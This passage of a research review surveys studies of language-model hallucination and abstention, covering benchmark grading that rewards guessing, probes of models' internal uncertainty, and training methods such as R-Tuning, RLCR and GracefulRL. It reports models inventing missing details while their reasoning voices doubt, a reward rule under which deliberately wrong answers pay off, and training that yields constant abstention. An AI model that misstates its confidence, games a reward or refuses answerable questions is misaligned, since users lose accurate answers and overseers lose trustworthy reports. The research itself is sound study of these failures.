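Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, found the same kind of substitution with pictures. They made small changes to familiar images, such as adding a leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic neutral counting questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

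The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17 percent accuracy, and 76 percent of their answers were the ones expected for the familiar original.

| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Logos | Points, circles, stripes or curves changed | 6.1% |
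| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions | Illusion removed in some pictures | 50.9% |

The illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Without them, the average falls to about 11 percent.

A model can answer "two" for an ordinary chicken without looking at its legs, so perfect scores on the unaltered pictures don't prove that the models could count. The patterned grids were new, so the models could not have memorized them, yet accuracy was still low. Some of the errors may come from poor counting. But more than half of the wrong answers on the grids matched the surrounding pattern, which suggests that familiarity within a single picture can also mislead a model.

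The researchers found evidence that the part of the models that processes images had encoded the extra leg. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, on that part of the models, and it could tell the number of legs with 95 percent accuracy. However, a probe can't show whether the rest of the model was able to use this information.

Changing the pictures gives more direct evidence that familiar surroundings cause errors. Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent and cut the share of familiar answers from 76 to 35 percent. Familiar answers fell by about 41 points but accuracy rose by only 21, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of them. Adding a name such as "Adidas" to the altered pictures lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

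Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the picture helped very little. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40 percent on some questions, but reasoning beyond that point was associated with lower accuracy. Vo and colleagues also found that GPT-5 and Grok 4 performed poorly. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures describe the systems of 2025, not the limit of what current models can do.

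### Recognizing that a question has no answer

Reasoning models can also give an answer to an unanswerable question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on mathematics problems that other researchers had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. One problem is to find the value of an expression containing the symbol ⊗, with no definition of the operation. The prompt included instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if the problem lacked information.

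The models sometimes made up the missing detail, such as a handling charge of $9.99, and calculated an answer from it. At other times they kept reasoning until they reached their length limit, even after writing that the problem might lack information.

To find out whether the models could recognize the flaw, the researchers interrupted their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. The models could then correctly abstain in more than half of the cases where they had run out of space, and in a smaller but notable share of those where they had invented an answer. Because a model might write "I don't know" by chance, the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave the right reason. But asking this reveals that the problem is flawed, so a correct explanation shows that the model can find the flaw when told to look, not that it had already found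 it.

The researchers then trained probes to separate answerable from unanswerable problems using activations recorded during the reasoning. Accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80 percent by the end for most models. The probes may have relied partly on the wording of the problems. In Kazei's experiments with factual questions, a classifier given only the text and basic information about each question was almost as good as a probe of Qwen3-1.7B's activations at predicting whether the model would answer correctly.

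Even so, the signal was useful. Liu and colleagues built a system that monitored a model's activations during reasoning and steered it toward abstaining when the problem appeared unanswerable. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable problems and how accurately it solved answerable ones, with and without this system.

| Model | Abstention, before | Abstention, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
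|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The models abstained much more often with little loss of accuracy, which suggests that they often had enough information to abstain but did not act on it. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning, the models also gave "I don't know" a lower probability in cases that ended in failure than in cases that ended in abstention. In the failures, the signal to abstain may therefore have been too weak to stop the model from answering.

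The Polish models are a clearer case of a signal that had almost no effect on behavior, because they distinguished invented names from famous ones but still answered. Associated errors in Llama 3 are different. The model's internal states for these errors look much like those for correct answers, so training has less of a difference to learn from. When Cheang and colleagues trained models to refuse the questions behind unassociated errors, the refusal rate reached 82 percent. The same approach reached only 33 percent for associated errors.

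### How close this is to what happens in image networks

Claude's default refusal resembles the mechanism in Dietterich and Guyer's Familiarity Hypothesis, which is that an image network gives novel objects low scores because they lack familiar features. Claude refuses to answer about Michael Batkin because nothing suppresses its "can't answer" features, so it doesn't need to detect anything special about his name. Andrej Karpathy's name is more like a fox that an image classifier confidently labels "dog", because both activate enough familiar features to produce an answer.

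Intervention experiments support each account separately. Blurring known objects made them look more novel to an image network, and suppressing "known answer" features made Claude decline a question it had answered before. But the experiments changed different things in different systems, so the claim that the two systems share a mechanism is still based on analogy.

The "unknown" features in Gemma become active for unfamiliar names, but they may still fit the analogy. Anthropic's diagram suggests that in Claude, unfamiliar-name features are active by default and known names suppress them. Such a feature would respond to missing familiarity, much like the absence features that Dietterich and Guyer found in image networks, where missing fur counts against "dog". It is unclear whether Gemma's features work this way.

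In an ordinary image classifier, familiarity affects only which label the classifier picks, but in Claude it also affects whether the model answers.

The connection to altered puzzles and pictures is weaker. Researchers showed that resemblance to something familiar causes errors by changing a puzzle's setting or removing a picture's background, but they did not trace those errors to particular features. A "known answer" signal might lead the model to answer the chameleon puzzle too readily, or the familiar wording might make the original solution the most likely next text. Researchers could test the first explanation by suppressing "known answer" features while a model works on the altered puzzle. If the model still answered no, the familiar wording would be the more likely cause.

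## How grading rewards guessing, and how often current models abstain

After post-training, some language models decline by default and others answer by default. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers push models toward answering because of the tests used to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores at least as well by guessing as by abstaining.

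If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are:

answering: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

"I don't know": 0

Answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being a stranger's birthday, so a model that guesses on 3,650 such questions will score about 10 points, while a model that abstains will score none. The guesser loses no points for its roughly 3,640 wrong dates.

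Kalai and colleagues prove that a model always has some guess with an above-zero chance of being right. They assume that the number of plausible answers is finite and that at least one is right, so the answers' probabilities of being right must add up to at least 1 and can't all be zero. The result also covers models that can search the web, because a guess still scores better on average than a blank answer when the search finds nothing.

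This is the best strategy for a test-taker who knows the grading and cares only about the score. The proof doesn't show that real models follow it. In their post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that accuracy scores motivate developers to build models that guess.

### Ten popular benchmarks

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, or standard tests, to find out how common this kind of grading is. Eight came from two well-known leaderboards. The others were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten grade responses as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

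The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets a 5 or 6, and a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets a 3 or 4. "I don't know" could easily get a 3 or 4, so even this benchmark may give a made-up answer a higher score.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some tests outside it do reward abstention. In one test of social bias, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Humanity's Last Exam publishes a calibration error alongside its main score, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrong, and reported 0 percent confidence each time, would have a calibration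 error of zero.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how an accuracy score can hide a large difference between two models.

| Result | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would put o4-mini two percentage points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48 percent of the questions (its coverage) and got 54 percent of those wrong (its selective risk), while o4-mini answered 99 percent and got 76 percent of those wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show how either would have scored if only how often it guessed had changed.

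### Confidence targets

Some exams for people discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a target *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then:

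*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*, so the expected score is positive exactly when the chance of being right is above the target.

| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

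At a target of 0.75, a model that is 60 percent likely to be right should abstain, because it would lose 0.6 points on average by answering. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but its formula gives 3.) A target of zero is the same as ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

A model has what Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated target and abstains when it is below. Testers can check for this without having the model report a percentage, by asking the same questions with different targets and comparing how often the model is right and wrong.

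A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, however, and users seldom state how harmful an error would be. Kalai and colleagues agree that the penalty would ideally match the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They would accept somewhat arbitrary or even random targets as long as the instructions state them. One model could then be the best at every target. With an unstated target, a model that abstains more would do better under heavy penalties, and one that guesses more would do better under light penalties.

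Stated targets make the grading fair, but the developer still has to choose what a chatbot should do by default when a user asks a question without giving a target. Grading every error alike also penalizes a date that is off by a day as much as one that is off by a century.

How much the choice of target matters depends on which models are being compared. On the SimpleQA results, deducting just 0.05 points for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. That penalty corresponds to a target of about 5 percent. Few users would want a chatbot to state an answer it thought was 95 percent likely to be wrong, so nobody needs to know exactly how harmful an error is to prefer the cautious model here.

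Researchers also disagree about which tests should penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues would add confidence targets to mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Jackson and colleagues distinguish factual questions, where a model should never make up an answer, from tasks such as writing new software features, where a failed attempt may still be useful. A programmer can run a proposed repair to see whether it works, but a reader can't check an invented date that way.

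### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, takes away a point for each wrong answer to a factual question. The original questions from Jackson and colleagues cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and a language model generated them from authoritative sources. The benchmark has three main measures:

accuracy = right answers / all questions

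hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

net score = percentage right − percentage wrong

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Deducting one point per error amounts to an unstated confidence target of 50 percent.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. On the original question set, Jackson and colleagues list GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57 percent and a net score of 20. The other figures follow from these:

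1. The model was wrong on 57 − 20 = 37 percent of all questions.
2. It failed to give the right answer on 100 − 57 = 43 percent.
3. Its hallucination rate was therefore 37/43, or about 86 percent.

GPT-5.5's 86 percent hallucination rate means that when it didn't give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It does not mean that 86 percent of its answers were wrong. The news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) incorrectly states that a Grok model hallucinated on about 22 percent of the questions. The benchmark's page lists 22 percent as the model's hallucination rate, so its share of wrong answers must have been lower.

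Each model's rate also covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so models are compared on different questions, and a model that knows more is left with harder ones.

In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on the revised version 1.1, with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent, followed by Carbon at 11 percent. Some figures in the table are approximate because the missing values for two of these models were calculated by the same arithmetic.

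| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers, so which model scores higher depends on the penalty for errors. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. Fable would score higher if the penalty were less than about half a point, which corresponds to a target of roughly 35 percent. Someone who wants ideas to check might reasonably prefer Fable, but someone who will act on the answer without checking should prefer Carbon.

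Argon's 4 percent means that it rarely gave a wrong answer when it lacked the right one, but it answered fewer questions correctly than Carbon did. Its net score was not among the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

News reports have confused the two Gemini models. Voss gives Carbon a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, and Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. The benchmark's own page lists Argon as the least likely. The 4.2 percent may be Argon's rate before rounding.

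Most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original set, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of questions that had become too easy. The hallucination rate should change less, because questions that every model answers correctly never count toward it. Because the questions changed, GPT-5.5's 20 and Carbon's 54 are not strictly comparable, but the change would tend to understate the improvement. At launch in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones.

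Jackson and colleagues published 600 of the original questions, so developers might train on them. Any such training does not appear to have distorted the scores much. Across 86 models tested when version 1.1 appeared, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

AA-Omniscience is also one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, so a developer can raise a model's rank on a prominent leaderboard by making it guess less. This partly answers the complaint that only specialist tests penalize guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on the index partly to fewer hallucinations, which fits the argument about incentives but doesn't show that the index caused Google to reduce hallucinations.

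The leading models change quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon highest on the overall index as of November 18, 2026. A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate, since eight of its nine tests measure something other than hallucination.

### Questions that no model could answer

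Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, even if the model doesn't know it. Other questions have no answer, or lack information needed to answer them. If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, nobody can answer without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included such questions. Some had false premises, unclear intentions or no agreed answer, and others were about events after a model's training.

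The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. They counted a response as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out a flaw in the question or declined to answer. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. They also found that it was generally uncommon for models to abstain when they shouldn't.

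Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 models abstained about equally well on average whether they had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. Larger models know more, but that doesn't necessarily make them better at recognizing what is missing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

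Kirichenko and colleagues then compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, and worse even on mathematics and science, which their extra training emphasized. They often made up the missing information. They also expressed more doubt in their written reasoning than in their final answers, much like the open models that Liu and colleagues tested on flawed mathematics problems.

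Letting the models reason longer did not improve their abstention either. As the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and worsened on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of post-training, gives more direct evidence about the role of rewards. Abstention mostly improved while the developers trained it on example replies and on preferences between replies, then got worse during reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. We would expect this from the guessing result if "I don't know" earned the same reward as a wrong answer. However, abstention on questions with missing context had already dropped sharply during training on example replies, perhaps because those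 examples rarely included such questions.

A simple instruction describing when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain in more of the cases where they should, with little increase in unnecessary abstention. Some of the failure therefore came from how the models interpreted their task. The researchers doubt that instructions solve the underlying problem.

*AbstentionBench* used a small language model to decide which responses counted as abstention, and its labels matched human labels only 88 percent of the time. The models it tested, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old.

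### Newer models and longer answers

Newer results suggest that reasoning can make some models abstain more. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as paintings by little-known artists and research papers that don't exist. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning switched on, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. The drop in abstention that Kirichenko and colleagues found may therefore come from how developers train particular models to reason, rather than from reasoning itself.

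The models also handled invented items better than obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no trace in the training data, while an obscure painting leaves just enough to make a model guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar pattern with the invented name Michael Batkin and the real name Andrej Karpathy.

The main part of *HalluHard* tests longer conversations, in which a model can mix sound statements with invented ones. It has 950 opening questions on law, medical guidelines, research and programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions for each, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. For every subject except programming, an automated judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited sources and reads them in full where it can. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't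 support the claim.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0 percent without web search and 30.2 percent with it. GPT-5.2 with reasoning had rates of 53.8 and 38.2 percent. These rates measure something different from AA-Omniscience's, because they are mostly shares of the claims a model made. The table shows how often each kind of check failed on the research questions.

| Model | Cited source failed the check | Source did not support the claim |
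|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources but left many claims that the sources didn't support. In one case, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that don't change over time. Such errors are hard to notice because the citation leads to a real paper on the right subject.

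Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, however, later replies contained fewer hallucinations, apparently because the questions became narrower.

The rates are high partly because the test is demanding. Fan and colleagues chose subjects with many obscure details, and they count a true claim as a hallucination if its citation doesn't support it. In a check of about 120 claims from the research questions, their judge agreed with human annotators on 97 percent of references but only 88 percent of content. The models date from late 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how often models from late 2026 make such errors.

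Everyday questions often call for a qualified answer rather than a refusal. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. They judged accuracy, consistency and balance, and whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and recognized when its information might be out of date.

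Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several also gave one rule for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They could have explained that the answer depends on where the person lives, which would have been a better reply than "I don't know". A test that sorts responses into right, wrong and abstained has no suitable category for that kind of answer.

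In a separate trial, Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and identified 39 major errors in five months. Most of the chatbots it asked said an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept giving wrong answers. The charity chose claims that were already misleading people, so the 39 errors are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong in general. They do show that a chatbot may answer confidently about a new event before reliable information exists, when abstaining would be most useful.

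## Training language models to say they do not know

Grading that gives no credit for abstaining encourages guessing in training as well as on benchmarks. Developers can instead train models on examples of abstention, or reward them for abstaining. There are four things to check about any such method:

- whether the model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong
- how many right answers it loses
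- whether it answers less often when a user asks for more certainty
- whether the behavior carries over to new kinds of question

### Rewriting the example replies

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that it usually teaches guessing, because every example question comes with an answer, even if the model never learned that answer in pretraining. Their method works as follows:

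1. Ask the pretrained model every question in the training set.
2. Separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
3. Write an example reply to each question that gives the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
4. Fine-tune the model on these replies.

The model is therefore trained on the correct answer even for questions it got wrong, and learns to label that answer uncertain. In another version, the statement of uncertainty replaces the answer, which is closer to training a model to abstain. Zhang and colleagues also divided the questions without an answer key, by asking the model each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as uncertain.

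Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. To judge whether the models' confidence was useful, they ranked each model's answers from most to least confident and computed average precision, which is highest when all the right answers come first. On factual questions from subjects left out of the training, the largest model scored 77.3 percent with the method and 64.1 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with the method, at 74.6 percent, than with ordinary fine-tuning, at 78.1 percent. Average precision does not show how many right answers a user would lose by rejecting answers below a particular confidence threshold. The models could also state only two levels of confidence, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

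The trained models refused 87 to 99 percent of questions with false premises or invented concepts, compared with 1 to 35 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But refusal was the correct response to all of these questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

### Learning when to refuse, or only the words

Fine-tuning can teach a model the wording of a refusal without teaching it to recognize when it lacks an answer. Suppose a model got most of the training questions about medieval kings wrong. It could fit the fine-tuning examples by detecting when it lacks an answer, or by responding "I am unsure" whenever a question mentions a medieval king. Both would work equally well in training, but the shortcut would fail on a new subject and make the model refuse questions about kings that it can answer correctly. In Kazei's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B refused only questions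 about recent events, and seemed to rely on such a shortcut.

To find out which training examples affect abstention, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions. These estimate how a model's behavior would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

influence of example *z* = −∇*f*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 questions where it should, and *L*(*z*) is the training penalty for the example *z*. ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises each quantity fastest, and *H* describes how the total penalty curves as the parameters change. An example has a positive influence if learning from it would make those abstentions more likely.

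One example with a positive influence was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which was declined because she is fictional. An example with a negative influence was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", which was answered with a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues then retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, changing the 2.5 percent of examples with the highest or lowest influence. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting the replies in these examples as abstentions made the models abstain on more unanswerable questions, and rewriting them as answers had the opposite effect. Both kinds of rewriting had more effect than rewriting random examples.

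The gains were largest for questions with no known answer and questions with false premises, the two kinds the researchers had used to choose the examples. They were much smaller for matters of opinion and questions with missing context. The models had therefore learned something more specific than a general habit of refusing, but they had not learned to recognize every kind of unanswerable question.

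### Rewards for three outcomes

Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model writes itself, so the rewards depend on what that model can get right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used three rewards, where *τ* is a confidence target:

- right answer: 1 − *τ*
- wrong answer: −*τ*
- "I don't know": 0

This is Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with every score multiplied by 1 − *τ*, so the model again scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target.

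In practice, the model may never learn this. For each question, it writes several replies, and training makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose it writes two right answers and two wrong ones. At a target of 65 percent, each right answer earns 0.35 and each wrong one −0.65. At 85 percent, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. Either way, the right answers are 0.5 above the average and the wrong ones 0.5 below, so the model learns the same thing. The target matters only if at least one of the replies is an abstention.

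Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 504 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, with targets of 60, 75 and 90 percent. They tested it with targets of 65 and 85 percent on 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from another dataset, NQ-Open.

They compared this with an answer selector. The original model always proposes an answer, and a separate copy of it estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the target. They trained the copy on 8,000 proposed answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and calibrated its estimates on another 500 questions. A simpler filter used calibrated estimates from the original model itself.

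The table gives averages over both targets and, for the trained systems, over three runs with different random seeds. The score is the average reward per question, so a system that always abstained would score zero.

| System | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | TriviaQA, score | NQ-Open, right | NQ-Open, wrong | NQ-Open, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the target | 45% | 34% | −0.14 | 15% | 42% | −0.28 |
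| Best version with reinforcement learning | 22% | 6% | 0.01 | 5% | 5% | −0.02 |
| Original model's own estimates | 16% | 5% | 0.02 | 4% | 7% | −0.03 |
| Trained selector | 26% | 4% | 0.04 | 5% | 4% | −0.01 |

On TriviaQA, the selector removed almost 90 percent of the original model's wrong answers but also about 40 percent of its right ones. Reinforcement learning removed slightly fewer wrong answers but more than half of the right ones. Its results also varied from run to run. Making the reward depend on the stated target, instead of using a fixed one, raised the score in two runs and lowered it in the third.

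The model trained by reinforcement learning barely responded to new targets. When the target rose from 65 to 85 percent, the share of TriviaQA questions it answered fell by 2.0 points. That share fell by 2.2 points in a version whose rewards ignored the stated target, so even this small response may not have come from the rewards. In contrast, the share the selector answered fell from about 41 to 21 percent, because the selector compares its estimates directly with the target.

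At the 85 percent target, 89 percent of the answers the selector let through on TriviaQA were right, but only 66 percent were right on NQ-Open, so estimates calibrated on TriviaQA were too high on NQ-Open. On average, none of the systems did better on NQ-Open than always abstaining would have.

The automatic grading made the systems look somewhat worse than they were. A check of 150 replies found 40 correct ones that it had marked wrong. With these corrected, the selector kept its advantage on TriviaQA, but its NQ-Open score was still not above zero. The 12 reinforcement learning runs took only about 24 hours in total on one machine, so their results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve with the method.

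### Rewarding an honest confidence

Developers can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, which lets users choose a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about the question, answers it, considers how it might be wrong and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

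- right answer: 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong answer: −*q*²

The squared part is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. This means that the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is *p*, the expected reward works out as:

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The table shows the rewards for an answer that is 60 percent likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
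|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Overstating the confidence by 30 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 30 points. If a model reports its true probability of being right, *p*, its expected reward is *p*². This rises with *p*, so the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

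Damani and colleagues prove that some other proper scoring rules lack this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reported 60 percent confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would do better to give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence, which would earn 0. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so it cannot outweigh the point for a right answer.

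"Beyond Binary Rewards" trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. To create uncertainty, the paper removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, on accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE).

| Training | HotpotQA, accuracy | HotpotQA, ECE | Six other datasets, accuracy | Six other datasets, ECE |
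|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point but made the model's stated confidence much more accurate. Most of the benefit came from the new reward, since merely asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its expected calibration error only from 37 to 34 percent.

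The model was well calibrated, but it was not good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, its stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one only 69 percent of the time, so any confidence threshold would remove many right answers and let many wrong ones through. On unfamiliar datasets, the model was still overconfident, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100 percent.

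In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty. On other subjects, this reduced the ECE from 25 to 18 percent but also lowered accuracy from 50.9 to 43.8 percent. They suggest that the fine-tuning may have made the model forget some of what it had learned.

### When training produces constant abstention

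*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding three outcomes can produce a model that always abstains. The rewards are 1 for success, *c* for abstaining or taking some other safe option, and 0 for an error. Subtracting *c* from each reward gives the same rule that Terven and colleagues used, with *c* as the target.

In one test, a small network could solve a maze for the full reward or go to an easily reached safe square for a smaller one. When the safe square was worth 0.1, the network stopped using it and made many errors, but at 0.3 or more it always went there. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics with *c* at 0.4, also ended up always abstaining.

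A model in this state gains little from trying anything else. Suppose it abstains on 99 percent of its attempts at a problem and gets the other 1 percent right. With *c* at 0.4, its expected reward is 0.406. Doubling its right answers to 2 percent would raise that only to 0.412, so training hardly pushes it to change. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) log *p*_S + *c* log(1 − *p*_E)

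Here *p*_S is the probability of success and *p*_E is the probability of an error. Doubling the right answers from 1 to 2 percent now adds 0.6 × log 2, or 0.42, and doubling them from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would add the same amount.

The researchers trained models on mathematics problems with five values of *c*, and paired each value with an instruction. At zero, the instruction was to always attempt an answer, and at 0.8, "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction reduced a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 percent, while the share of problems it solved fell by 3.1 percentage points.

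The model was still less cautious than its target implied. With *c* at 0.8, it should answer only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right. But it solved at most about 18 percent of the problems, so at least a third of its answers were wrong. This may be partly because of the logarithms. If a model solves a problem in 20 percent of its attempts and *c* is 0.8, the simple reward is highest when it always abstains, but GracefulRL's objective is highest when it attempts the problem a quarter of the time.

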